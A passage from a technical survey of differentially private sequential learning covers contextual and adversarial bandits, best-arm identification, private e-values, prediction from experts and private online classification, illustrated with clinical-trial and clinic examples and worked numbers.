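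Δ(X) is the effect for a patient with characteristics X, and R_min is the regret that any sensible algorithm incurs just to find the better drug for each patient. Estimating Δ(X) precisely adds more regret as d, the number of continuous characteristics, grows, because the doctor needs more patients and has to divide them more finely. To halve the standard error, the doctor has to accept 4 times the regret with a few fixed types of patient, 8 times with one continuous characteristic and 128 times with five.

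H measures how much regret a given precision requires. If the drugs differ by 20 points for everyone, H is 0.2. If they differ by 20 points for half of patients and not at all for the rest, H is 0.035 with one characteristic, because giving either drug to the second half adds no regret.

The new version of ConSE divides the space of patient characteristics into cubes and tests the drugs in each. Where the winner is unclear, it splits the cube and tests again with a larger batch. In the second half, it gives the losing drug to a small share of patients and sets that share separately for each cube size.

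An algorithm that only minimises regret can therefore be wasteful. Suppose a doctor treats a million patients, described by one characteristic, and the drugs differ by a lot for half of them and by about 1 point for the rest. Regret of order 10,000 is unavoidable because of the second group. The doctor could lose another 10,000 cures on extra experiments in the first group, and so measure the treatment effect there far better, without changing the order of the total, though a hospital might still object to doubling its regret.

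The doctor can't always tell how much of this extra experimenting is worthwhile, because a trial of this size can't distinguish a 1-point difference from no difference. If the second group's true effect is zero, that group has no unavoidable regret, and the extra experiments are no longer a small addition to the total regret. The algorithm therefore offers only the range of precision that is efficient in both cases.

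*Beyond ATE* defines privacy separately for the two releases, with joint privacy for the assignments and ordinary differential privacy for the estimate. Its batches have fixed lengths that don't depend on patients' characteristics, so DP-ConSE no longer has to randomise the lengths. The paper again finds that privacy does not worsen the growth rates.

The published algorithm falls short of that, partly because it adds too little noise. In batch i, which has r^i patients (r = 2^(d+2)), it adds noise of scale 2/(r^i·ε) to the difference between the drugs in each cube. That would be enough for an average over the whole batch, but each cube holds only a fraction of the patients. With two characteristics (d = 2), the fourth batch has 65,536 patients in 64 cubes, so the noise is 64 times too small for the stated ε. Adding the right amount wouldn't change the growth rates.

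The other difficulty is the number of patients required. The private version declares a winner in a cube only if the estimated difference exceeds (ln T)²/2^i. With one characteristic and a million patients, the last batch is the sixth and the threshold is about 3, while two cure rates can't differ by more than 1. The algorithm could declare winners only in a trial of about 300 million patients or more. Without privacy, the threshold in the million-patient trial is (ln T)/2^i, or about 22 percentage points. The theorem doesn't cover the tighter margins that a practical version would use.

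### Privacy limits bias

ConSE collects new data because adaptively collected averages are biased. Suppose a doctor tries drug B, which cures 60% of patients, on one patient, and gives it to a second only if the first recovers. If the first patient isn't cured, B's average stays at 0%. If the first is cured, B's average ends at 100% or 50%, depending on the second. The expected average is 48%, which is 12 points too low. Bandit algorithms produce the same bias on a larger scale, because they stop testing an arm after bad luck and keep testing it after good luck.

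Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, prove that private choices limit this effect. If the choices are (ε, δ)-private, the average reward of an arm with mean μ has a bias of at most

(e^ε − 1 + Tδ)·μ.

The proof treats the average as a weighted sum of outcomes. An outcome's weight is 1/N if the arm was chosen in that round and 0 otherwise, where N is the arm's final number of patients. An outcome can influence its own weight only by changing later choices, and therefore N. The weight depends only on the choices, so under pure privacy changing the outcome changes its expected weight by a factor of at most e^ε. The weights add up to 1, so the average is off by at most the same factor.

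In the two-patient example, the doctor can soften the rule and continue with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) after a cure and 1/(1+e^ε) after a failure.

| ε | Actual bias (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | 12 | none |
| 1 | 5.5 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

The bound is useless at ε = 1 and conservative at other values, but it holds for every private algorithm. It also requires a very small δ. With DP-ConSE's δ of 1/T, the term Tδ equals 1 and the bound is useless.

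A small ε need not add much regret in a long trial. Neel and Roth show that an existing private UCB algorithm can use an ε of order (ln T)^1.5/√(KT) and keep its worst-case regret at order √(KT·log T). For two arms and a million patients, that ε is about 0.04, ignoring constants.

They also correct significance tests that the doctor chooses after seeing the assignments. For a test at level a, the corrected threshold for the p-value is (a − b)/e^k, where b is a small allowance that the doctor picks and

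k = ε²T/2 + ε·√(T·ln(2/b)/2).

With 10,000 patients, a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the threshold is 0.005 at ε = 0.01, which is strict but usable, and about 10⁻³⁰ at ε = 0.1. So privacy makes arbitrary tests usable only when ε is well below the values that bandit experiments normally use.

### The smallest trial that finds the best drug

A doctor who only has to name the best drug can look for the shortest trial whose chance of a wrong answer is at most q. Jourdan and Azize protect the assignments, the recommendation and the stopping time. The stopping time needs protection because it depends on patients' outcomes and becomes public even where rules keep interim results confidential.

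They prove that any ε-private algorithm that meets the error limit for all cure rates needs on average at least T*·ln(1/(3q)) patients, where

1/T* = max over w of min over κ of Σₐ wₐ·d_ε(μₐ, κₐ).

Here w is the share of patients on each arm, κ is a rival list of cure rates under which a different arm is best, and d_ε is the same mixture of bad luck and changed outcomes as in the regret bound. The doctor chooses the shares that make the most confusing rival easiest to rule out. Unlike the regret bound, this bound holds for trials of any length. For cure rates of 60% and 50% and q = 1%, it gives the following minimum averages.

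| ε | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| no protection | 690 |
| 0.5 | 690 |
| 0.1 | 930 |
| 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 7,200 |

Privacy stops mattering once ε reaches about 0.2, half the 0.41 threshold for regret. In a low-regret trial nearly everyone takes A, so the doctor knows A's cure rate, and a misleading record has to make B appear to cure 60%. In this trial each drug gets about half of the patients, and the alternative that is hardest to rule out is that both cure about 55%. Luck explains this smaller shift more easily, so changing outcomes makes the drugs harder to tell apart only when ε is smaller. Under very strong protection, T* approaches (1/ε)·Σ 1/Δₐ, where the best arm is assigned the smallest gap. The number of patients then grows as 1/gap instead of 1/gap².

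The best private algorithms for this problem use a Top Two rule. The doctor divides patients between the current leader and a challenger, the arm with the weakest evidence that it is worse than the leader. The trial stops when the evidence that the leader is better passes a threshold for every other arm.

AdaP-TT (2023) did this with doubling batches and discarded old data. Under strong privacy, it matched the lower bound only if the arms' gaps were similar. AdaP-TT* (2024) removed that condition by replacing gap² with gap·min(3ε, gap) in its measure of evidence, but it still did not match the bound under weaker privacy. DP-TT, by Jourdan and Azize, keeps all the data and measures evidence with d_ε. As q shrinks to zero, its average trial length is up to 8 times the lower bound. The stopping threshold contributes a factor of 2, doubling batches contribute another, and always giving half of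 the patients to the leader contributes at most another.

The factor of 8 is a limiting result that describes trials with an accepted error q far below 1%. At q = 1%, ln(1/q) is only 4.6, while the part of the threshold that allows for noise is 43 after 1,000 patients on an arm at ε = 0.1.

In simulations with q = 1% and 1,000 runs per setting, DP-TT stopped earlier than AdaP-TT, AdaP-TT* and a version of DP-SE at every ε tested, from 0.001 to 125. The simulations used two sets of five arms. In the first, one arm had a success rate of 75% and the other four had 70%. In the second, one arm had 95%, three had 90% and one had 50%. In both sets, trial length stopped depending on ε once ε was above about 0.45, though DP-TT still needed twice as many patients there as a similar algorithm without privacy. A simple sufficient condition from the theory puts this change at ε = 0.25 for the first set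 and 2.94 for the second. The second figure is far too high because it comes from the 50% arm, which gets so few patients that it hardly affects the total.

### Tests that allow a look at any moment

A doctor who runs an ordinary significance test after every patient and stops at the first p-value below 5% will declare a useless drug effective much more than 5% of the time. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null at fair odds.

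Suppose the null hypothesis is that a drug cures 50% of patients, and the doctor hopes for 60%. Each cure multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1 under the null. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the doctor looks. If the drug does cure 60%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.020 per patient on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 149 patients.

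Noise can break the guarantee, because adding Laplace noise Z of scale b to the logarithm of the wealth multiplies the wealth by e^Z, whose mean is 1/(1 − b²). At b = 0.5 that mean is 1.33, so a gambler with no edge would seem to profit. In *Differentially Private E-Values*, Csillag and Mesquita (2025) shift the noise down just enough to bring the mean of e^Z back to 1, which takes a shift of −ln(1 − b²) for Laplace noise and half the variance for Gaussian noise.

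One patient's outcome can change the wealth in the example by a factor of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so its logarithm has a sensitivity of 0.405. At ε = 1, b is 0.405 and the shift is 0.18, which takes about 9 extra patients to offset. At ε = 0.5, the shift is 1.07, which takes 53 extra patients. At ε = 0.405 or below, b is at least 1, so the mean of e^Z is infinite and no shift works. Gaussian noise works for any ε but gives only approximate or Rényi privacy.

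The shift is a one-off loss, so its share of the evidence shrinks as the data grow. But a doctor who wants to check the results repeatedly incurs the loss at each check. Csillag and Mesquita compute a private e-value for each batch of new patients and multiply the results. By parallel composition, the privacy loss doesn't accumulate across batches. At ε = 1 with batches of 50, the shift removes 18% of the evidence in every batch.

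They tested the method by monitoring a prediction model whose error rate rose partway through the data. With Gaussian noise, the private alarm often went off at nearly the same time as the non-private one, even under strict privacy settings. Laplace noise was unavailable for most settings in this test, but it beat Gaussian noise in a test on phishing websites, where one record had little influence on the e-value.

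Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, worked out the most evidence per patient that any ε-private e-value can collect in the long run. For a null distribution P and an alternative Q, it is

the minimum over Q′ of KL(Q′ ‖ P) + ε·TV(Q′, Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and TV the total variation distance. This is d_ε again, in a third problem.

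They reach this rate by limiting each patient's multiplier to a range whose top is e^ε times its bottom, placed so that the average multiplier under the null stays at 1. The table shows the multipliers for the example and the number of patients needed to reach a wealth of 20, before any loss from noise.

| ε | Cure | Failure | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 or more | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 149 |
| 0.1 | × 1.05 | × 0.95 | 342 |
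| 0.01 | × 1.005 | × 0.995 | 3,034 |

The clipped logarithm has a sensitivity of up to ε, so it needs Laplace noise Z of scale 1, and at that scale the mean of e^Z is infinite. The gambler bets only a fraction of the wealth on each patient, which lowers the sensitivity slightly, so the noise scale can be below 1 and the mean is finite. The total loss grows only as the logarithm of the evidence collected.

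To allow repeated looks at the data, Jacobsen and colleagues use growing batches, so the noise makes up a smaller share of each successive batch. Between batches, the doctor sees the last released value and can stop at any time. After a minimum number of patients, the evidence always stays within a constant factor of the best possible. The doctor can set that factor close to 1, but then waits longer for the first result.

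They compared their test with DP-SPRT, a private form of Wald's sequential test, using a null success rate of 30%, error rates of 2.5%, and 100 runs per setting. Their test stopped earlier for every alternative and every ε they tried, although it split its privacy budget between two e-values, one against each hypothesis. They caution that a single experiment can't support strong conclusions.

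## Learning from sequences chosen by an adversary

So far, each drug has had a fixed cure rate for a given type of patient. That assumption fails if a virus mutates, or if patients change their behaviour because of what earlier patients received. Adversarial learning allows any sequence of outcomes, and regret compares the learner with the single option that did best over the whole sequence. Without privacy, a learner can keep regret to order √T even if the outcomes depend on its earlier choices, but such sequences can be far harder to learn from when privacy is required.

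### Prediction from experts

Suppose a clinic has N rules that predict, from a patient's answers on a form, whether the patient has a certain infection. The clinic uses one rule per patient. A laboratory test the next day gives the true answer, so the clinic can work out which of the N rules would have been right. This problem is called prediction from experts, and each rule is an expert. In round t, expert i has a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1, which here is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The learner picks an expert i_t and then sees the losses of all N experts. If L_t(i) is expert i's total loss over the first t rounds,

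Regret = E[Σₜ ℓ_t(i_t)] − minᵢ L_T(i).

The secret record is one patient's whole list of N losses, and the public output is the sequence of rules the clinic used.

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses in advance. For example, a new variant of the infection may make the best rule inaccurate in October, but the variant spreads the same way whichever rule the clinic uses. An adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. For example, people who want a sick note might find out which rule the clinic used last week and fill in the form to get the result they want.

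The privacy guarantee also has to hold when patients react to the learner's choices. Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define it through a game. In one round of its choice, the adversary prepares two versions of a patient's record, and the learner receives one of them. The adversary sees all the learner's choices, and the usual (ε, δ) bound limits how well it can tell which version the learner received. Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts*, prove privacy in this strong sense for all their algorithms and assume a fixed or random sequence only when they bound the regret. Their privacy guarantee therefore still holds if patients react, though the clinic's accuracy may suffer.

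### A private choice among many experts

The standard method for this problem, multiplicative weights, picks expert i in round t with probability proportional to

e^(−η·L_{t−1}(i)),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose three rules have made 10, 12 and 20 mistakes and η is 0.1. The clinic then picks them with probabilities of 46%, 37% and 17%.

One patient's record can change each total by at most 1, so it changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^η. The probability of picking any given expert therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2η), so a single draw is 2η-differentially private with no added noise.

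This is a case of the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007 for choosing privately from a list. It picks each option with probability proportional to e^(ε·score/(2s)), where s is the most that one person can change any score. Its error is small because it reveals only the option it picks. If the clinic published noisy totals for 1,000 rules at ε = 1, the Laplace noise would need a scale of 1,000, because one patient can change every total. With N rules, the exponential mechanism picks one whose total exceeds the lowest by at most 2·(ln N)/ε on average, which is about 14 mistakes in this example.

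Repeating the draw makes privacy harder to protect, because the first patient's record is part of the totals behind every later draw. The regret of multiplicative weights is at most about ηT + (ln N)/η, which is smallest at η = √((ln N)/T). With a million patients and 1,000 rules, η is 0.0026, the regret bound is about 5,300, and each draw has a privacy loss of 0.0053. These losses add up to 5,300 under basic composition, and to about 67 under advanced composition with δ = 10⁻¹². To bring the 67 down to 1, the clinic has to make η 40 times smaller, which raises the regret bound to about 105,000.

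Agarwal and Singh (2017), in *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning*, protect the totals instead of the draws. They release all N running totals through a binary tree and choose from the noisy totals, which gives regret of order

√(T·log N) + N·log N·(log T)²/ε.

They count the noise only once in their proof. Expected regret is a sum over rounds, and each round's expected loss depends on the distribution of that round's noise, not on how it relates to the noise in other rounds. The learner therefore does as well on average as if it had drawn its noise once, before the first round. Some totals need fewer tree blocks than others, so Agarwal and Singh add extra draws to give every total the same noise distribution.

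The privacy term grows slowly with the number of rounds T, but roughly in proportion to the number of experts N. With a million rounds and ε = 1, ignoring constants, it is about 4,400 for ten experts and 1.3 million for 1,000 experts, which is more than the number of rounds.

### Switching rarely

With many experts, it is better to draw less often. In 2010, Sascha Geulen, Berthold Vöcking and Melanie Winkler published the shrinking dartboard, a version of multiplicative weights that rarely changes its choice. Each expert has a patch of the board with area equal to its weight. The learner throws one dart and uses the expert it hits. After each round, every patch shrinks by a factor of e^(−η·loss). If the dart is still inside the chosen expert's patch, the learner keeps that expert, and otherwise it throws again at the shrunken board. In every round, each expert's probability is exactly the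 same as under multiplicative weights, but the learner throws again in at most about a fraction η of rounds. In the example, that is 2,600 throws instead of a million.

The timing of the throws still reveals outcomes. A dart can fall outside its patch only if the current expert has just made a mistake, so if the clinic changes its rule after Alice's visit, the old rule was wrong about Alice. Asi, Feldman and colleagues hide such mistakes by also throwing again with probability p in every round, regardless of the data. The chance of a new throw is then p if the rule was right about Alice and at most about p + η if it was wrong, so the two chances differ by a factor of at most 1 + η/p.

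A larger p hides the timing better but adds more throws, each with its own privacy loss. Under pure privacy, the total loss is η/p + 16Tpη, which is smallest when p is of order 1/√T. The regret is then of order √T·(log N)/ε. This was the first purely private method whose regret grows more slowly than T when there are more experts than rounds. Under approximate privacy the losses add up more slowly, so p can be larger, of order T^(−1/3), and the regret is of order

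√(T·log N) + T^(1/3)·(log(1/δ))^(1/3)·(log N)/ε.

The first term is the regret without privacy, and the second grows more slowly with T. The next table gives the regret bounds for 1,000 experts at ε = 1. The bounds include the constants from the proofs and use the best values of η and p. For approximate privacy, δ = 10⁻¹².

| Method | A million rounds | A trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 5,300 | 5.3 million |
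| New draw every round, approximate privacy | 105,000 | 105 million |
| Private dartboard, pure privacy | 55,000 | 55 million |
| Private dartboard, approximate privacy | 50,000 | 6.4 million |

Asi, Feldman and colleagues describe the cost of privacy as negligible. Their bound nearly supports this after a trillion rounds, but after a million rounds it is still more than nine times the bound without privacy.

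*Private Online Learning via Lazy Algorithms* (Asi, Koren and colleagues, 2024) reduces the second term to order T^(1/3)·(log N)/ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms of T and 1/δ. Its learner considers switching only once per batch of about 1/ε rounds, which is every ten patients at ε = 0.1, so it needs fewer random throws to hide the real ones. Batching adds little regret because a learner that rarely switches would usually have kept the same expert throughout the batch. With a million rounds, privacy stops affecting the growth rate once ε is above about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the earlier method.

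They also prove that this is close to the best possible for any method that either keeps its current expert or makes a fresh draw, and that reveals when it draws. Any such method must have regret of at least order √T + T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3), so a substantially lower regret would require a different kind of method. In November 2026, *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) still cited the 2024 rate.

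### When the best expert is rarely wrong

Regret of order √T is a poor guarantee if one of the rules is excellent. If the best rule makes 100 mistakes in a million patients, √T is 1,000, so the clinic could make about 1,100 mistakes, eleven times as many. Without privacy, the clinic can learn faster by setting η = √((ln N)/L*), where L* is the best rule's total loss. This lowers the regret to order √(L*·log N) + log N. With privacy, a higher η makes each draw reveal more about individual patients, and the dartboard algorithm keeps making random throws even while the current rule is making no mistakes.

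Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, tie the draws to mistakes instead of rounds:

1. The learner keeps its current expert until that expert's loss since the last check passes a threshold. It uses a standard noisy test called AboveThreshold, which reports only the first crossing and has the same privacy loss however many rounds it watches.
2. If r is the loss since the last check, the learner keeps the expert with probability e^(−ηr).
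3. Otherwise it draws a new expert by multiplicative weights.

Waiting for several mistakes protects Alice in the second step. Her record can change r by at most 1, which matters a lot if r is 1 and very little if r is 50. Li and Ye show that her record changes the chance of a new draw by a factor of at most e^a if r is at least 1/(e^a − 1), which is about 9.5 for a = 0.1. Her record also counts towards only one check, because each check starts from zero.

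The number of draws is now of order ηL* plus logarithmic terms, instead of growing with T. The learner can therefore use a high η when L* is small, and the regret is of order √(L*/ε), apart from logarithmic factors and terms of order 1/ε. For constant ε, this matches the best possible non-private rate up to logarithmic factors.

However, the constants are far too large for the clinic. The proof for pure privacy requires η to be at most ε/(5,040·ln T). With 1,000 rules, a million patients and ε = 1, the term (ln N)/η is at least about 480,000, even if the best rule never makes a mistake.

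### Participants who react to earlier choices

All the regret bounds for lazy methods assume an oblivious adversary. If a clinic keeps the same rule for hundreds of patients, people who want to fool it have plenty of time to do so.

Asi, Feldman and colleagues prove that an adaptive adversary can force any purely private learner to have regret proportional to T if there are at least 2T experts and ε is at most 1/10. A simplified version of the argument uses T + 1 yes-or-no questions. The adversary chooses the answer to each question by coin toss, and that answer is the same for every patient. Each question has two experts, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the expert with the wrong answer has a loss of 1. Once the learner picks either expert, the adversary gives both of them a loss of 1 in every later round.

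The learner therefore has to answer a new question in every round. At least one question is never asked, so one expert has no losses and the regret equals the number of mistakes. Without privacy, the learner can avoid mistakes after the first round, because the losses in that round reveal all the answers. A private learner can't do this, because its choices would reveal nearly the whole record.

1. If the learner received blank records, its guesses would have nothing to do with the answers. The chance of getting at least 90% of T questions right would be at most e^(−0.37T).
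2. The blank records and the real ones differ in T entries, so by group privacy that event is at most e^(εT) times as likely on the real records.
3. At ε = 0.1, the chance is therefore at most e^(−0.27T), and the learner almost certainly gets more than a tenth of the questions wrong.

An oblivious adversary can't do this because it doesn't know which questions to stop using. The learner can find one expert that is right and keep using it, so its choices reveal only one answer.

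Approximate privacy weakens the argument, because the allowance δ also grows when many records change. Asi, Feldman and colleagues instead use the result that no private method can publish the answers to most of p questions from only about √p/log p patients. They use it to show that the regret must be proportional to T if ε is below about 1/(√T·log T). For a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.00007, far stricter than any practical setting.

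Li and Ye extend the result to ordinary values of ε by imagining a learner that ignores most of its data. Take any learner with privacy parameter ε and regret R on sequences where some expert never makes a mistake. Build a second learner that copies its choices but passes each patient's losses to it only with probability q, and otherwise passes a list of zeros. Each patient now affects the choices only with probability q, so the privacy parameter falls to about qε. The original learner still sees an expert with no losses, so its expected loss on the patients it sees is at most R, and the loss over all patients is at most R/q. If q is about 1/(ε√T·log T), the second learner is so private that its regret must be proportional to T. The first learner's regret must then be at least of order qT, or

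√T/(ε·log T).

With a million rounds and ε = 1, that is about 72, ignoring constants. Without privacy, a learner with a perfect expert among two million would make about 15 mistakes. The gap widens quickly with T because the non-private count grows only as log N.

This lower bound nearly matches the regret of plain multiplicative weights with a new draw in every round, which is of order √(T·log N·log(1/δ))/ε against any adversary. So when people react to the algorithm's choices, limiting how often it switches experts can improve the growth rate by at most logarithmic factors. But the lower bounds apply only when there are at least twice as many experts as rounds. With ten experts, the method of Agarwal and Singh has regret of order √T against adaptive adversaries too, even under pure privacy.

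### Seeing only one outcome per patient

A doctor choosing between K drugs whose effects can change over time in any way faces an adversarial bandit problem. The standard method, EXP3, is multiplicative weights with estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that drug and sets the other drugs' estimates to zero. The estimates are correct on average, and the regret is of order √(KT·log K).

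Dividing by a small probability makes some patients' outcomes very influential. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2017), in *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit*, calculate that EXP3 has a privacy loss of up to 2 per round, or 2T in total. Asi, Raman and Talwar (2025), in *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits*, construct examples in which the privacy loss in a single round grows with T. One patient's outcome changes the probabilities in later rounds, and EXP3 divides the later losses by those probabilities, so the effect of the change is hard to limit. Asi, Raman and Talwar also could not verify Tossou and Dimitrakakis's second bound, which relies on EXP3's inherent privacy.

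In 2017, Agarwal and Singh, and independently Tossou and Dimitrakakis, avoided this problem by adding noise to every outcome before the learner uses it. Their methods have regret of order √(KT)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. These methods satisfy local privacy, and Basu and colleagues' lower bound shows that no locally private method can do much better.

Asi, Raman and Talwar improve on this when the doctor is trusted. Their method turns any bandit algorithm that can handle noisy losses into a private one:

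1. The algorithm names a drug, and the doctor gives it to the next τ patients.
2. The doctor averages their losses and adds one draw of Laplace noise of scale 1/(τε).
3. The algorithm receives the noisy average as if it were the loss of a single round.

Each patient contributes to only one average, so the noisy averages and the choices based on them are ε-private. Noise can make an average negative or very large, so Asi, Raman and Talwar use an existing algorithm designed for losses with extreme values.

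Larger batches reduce the noise but make every bad choice affect more patients. Ignoring constants, the regret is

√(KT·(τ + 1/(τε²))).

At τ = 1 and small ε, this is √(KT)/ε, the local rate. The best batch size is τ = 1/ε, which gives √(KT/ε). The next table shows both rates for ten drugs and a million patients, again ignoring constants.

| ε | Batch size | Central model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
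| 1 | 1 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 32,000 | 316,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | no useful bound |

This was the first proof that central privacy allows lower regret than local privacy in adversarial bandits. Under local privacy, regret must grow in proportion to T once ε is below about 1/√T, or 0.001 here, while the batched method still learns as long as ε is well above 1/T. The advantage comes from averaging before adding noise, as it does when cure rates are fixed. The regret bound assumes an oblivious adversary. The lower bounds for adaptive adversaries also apply here, because a bandit learner gets less information than one that observes every loss.

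Asi, Raman and Talwar also consider a doctor who has N treatment guidelines, each of which recommends one of the K drugs for each patient. If there are no more guidelines than drugs, the doctor can treat each guideline as an arm, with regret of order √(NT/ε). If there are many guidelines, adding noise to every outcome gives a regret bound that grows with N only as √(log N) but is proportional to 1/ε. A third method, for many guidelines and a very small ε, combines batches with approximate privacy, and its regret grows as T^(2/3).

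For drugs with fixed cure rates, central privacy adds a separate term of order K·(log T)/ε, which becomes negligible in long trials. In the adversarial bound, privacy multiplies the whole regret by 1/√ε, however long the trial. Nobody knows whether every method must have this factor, but Asi, Raman and Talwar show that it is unavoidable for methods that quickly stop using a drug that looks bad.

Suppose drug A has a loss of 1/2 for every patient and drug B has a loss of 1, and the learner soon reduces B's share of patients to γ. Giving B to those patients adds γT/2 to the total loss over the whole trial. Now suppose that B's loss drops to 0 partway through. Group privacy implies that the learner can hardly react until it has seen about 1/ε outcomes on the improved drug. Collecting them takes 1/(εγ) patients, most of whom get A and so have a loss 1/2 higher than they would on B. Raising γ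 shortens this delay but gives B to more patients while it is worse. The two extra losses are equal at γ = 1/√(εT), where each is √(T/ε)/2. With a million patients and ε = 0.01, the learner would have to keep 1% of patients on a drug that looks bad, and its extra loss would be about 5,000 whether or not B improves. The argument covers EXP3 and its batched versions, but it leaves open whether a method that abandons bad drugs more slowly could do better.

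## Releasing a rule or releasing only predictions

The clinic in the previous section picked from N rules and tried to do nearly as well as the best one. Now suppose that one rule predicts every patient's test result correctly, and the clinic only has to find it. The set of possible rules, called the class, may be infinite. In each round the clinic publishes a rule, a patient arrives with answers on a form, and the laboratory reports the true result. The clinic makes a mistake whenever the published rule predicts the patient's result incorrectly. The secret record is one patient's answers and result, and the public output is the whole sequence of rules.

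### The mistakes nobody can avoid

Without privacy, the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, d, determines how many mistakes the clinic must expect. Its definition uses trees in which each node is a patient, with one branch for infected and one for not infected. The class shatters a tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class fits all the results along that path. The dimension d is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters.

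An adversary can force d mistakes by walking down this tree and making each result the opposite of the clinic's prediction. A clinic that randomizes its predictions can lower the expected number of mistakes, but not below d/2. In 1988, Nick Littlestone gave an algorithm that makes at most d mistakes. For each patient, it divides the rules that fit all earlier results into those that predict "infected" and those that predict "healthy", and follows the group with the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole set, because placing the current patient above their two trees would then make a deeper tree. Each mistake rules out the group the algorithm followed, so it lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

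*Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) notes that d is at most the logarithm of the number of rules, so a class of 1,000 rules has a dimension of at most 9. Some simple infinite classes have infinite dimension. If the rule is "infected if the temperature is at least c" and c can be any number, the adversary can keep choosing a temperature between the highest healthy one and the lowest infected one, so the clinic never stops making mistakes.

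### Learning privately from a fixed sample

The same number, d, also determines whether the clinic can privately learn a rule from a random sample. Suppose the clinic receives all its examples at once, drawn at random from one population, and publishes a single rule that should be accurate for new patients. Under approximate privacy, it can learn a class this way exactly when d is finite, which is also exactly when it can learn the class online without privacy. Without privacy, a moderate random sample is enough to find a good temperature cut-off, but no private method can learn one on an unlimited scale.

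*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) proves that finite d is enough by constructing an algorithm that returns the same rule on many separate random samples. The clinic can safely publish this rule because it doesn't depend on any one person's record. The algorithm is guaranteed to return the rule on only a fraction 1/((d+1)·2^(2^d+1)) of samples, which is 1 in 16 for d = 1 but 1 in 52 billion for d = 5, so the method needs enormous samples. Later work cut the sample size to about d⁶, and Lyu's *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) cut it to about d⁵. In October 2026, Moran and Yan's *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* reduced it to order d·log d. Some classes need order d examples even without privacy, so little room for improvement remains in the worst case. Moran and Yan make no claim about computing time.

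### Three markets

A class of three rules illustrates what privacy changes when the clinic publishes a rule in every round. Suppose one of three markets, North, South or East, sold contaminated food. Each patient shopped at one of them, and the infected patients are exactly those who shopped at the contaminated one. The class has one rule for each market, and its dimension is 1.

Without privacy protection, the clinic predicts "healthy" for everyone until a patient tests positive. That patient's market is the source, so the clinic makes one mistake in total. But the published rule changes right after that visit, so anyone reading it can learn where the patient shopped and that the test was positive.

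A private clinic can keep predicting "healthy" while it uses AboveThreshold, the noisy test from the previous section, to check whether the number of positive results has crossed a threshold. When the test detects a crossing, the clinic makes one more private release to identify the market. The threshold must be high enough that noise alone is unlikely to trigger the test in any of T rounds, so it grows with log T. With ε = 1 for the test and a 99% chance of success, the standard guarantee for AboveThreshold limits the clinic to about 300 mistakes with a million patients and 530 with a trillion.

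Ramponi and Sanyal (2022), in *Do you pay for Privacy in Online learning?*, asked whether a private learner can always make only a finite number of mistakes, or whether some class forces about √T/ε extra mistakes. For approximate privacy with a small δ, the answer lies between these two possibilities.

### Hiding informative patients among dummies

Healthy East shoppers show that East is not the source, but they don't help the clinic decide between North and South. An adversary can therefore use them as dummies to hide a few informative North shoppers.

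Suppose that, on a million dummies, the clinic would publish "North shoppers are healthy" in every round with 99% probability. The adversary makes North the source and builds the sequence in advance, knowing the clinic's algorithm but not its random choices:

1. Split the remaining rounds into halves, and find the half in which the clinic is less likely to change its prediction for North shoppers for the first time.
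2. Put an infected North shopper at the start of that half. By privacy, this multiplies the chance of a change by at most e^ε.
3. Repeat within the rest of that half.

Each step halves the chance of a change and then raises it by at most a factor of e^ε, so for small ε the chance keeps shrinking. If the adversary continues in the earlier half, what the clinic would have done later no longer matters. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can insert four North shoppers per step, for a total of 64 among a million patients. If δ is negligible, the clinic is wrong about all 64 with probability at least 94%. Each doubling of T adds four more mistakes. If the adversary had put all the North shoppers at the start, a private clinic could have changed its prediction after about 80 of them with 99% probability, however long the sequence.

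*On the Growth of Mistakes in Differentially Private Online Learning* (Dmitriev, Szabó and Sanyal, 2024) uses this argument to prove that mistakes grow as (log T)/ε. The proof covers learners that, like this clinic, nearly always stick to one prediction on a sequence of dummies, but not a learner that keeps changing its prediction for North shoppers at random.

In *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2024) dealt with random guessing by using about as many markets as rounds. The adversary first sends healthy shoppers from randomly chosen markets. A learner that often guesses "infected" without evidence makes order √T mistakes on them. Otherwise, there is a market where it almost never guesses "infected" without evidence, and the adversary can apply the halving argument there.

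*The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) extended the result to every learner and almost every class, including the three markets. If δ is at most ε/T and T is large enough compared with d, a private learner must make at least order d·(log T)/ε mistakes. The factor d comes from repeating the attack at successive levels of a shattered tree. The only exceptions are a class with a single rule and a class with two rules that disagree about every patient. With two such rules, every patient reveals which one is right, so the adversary has no dummies.

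### Where the bounds still differ

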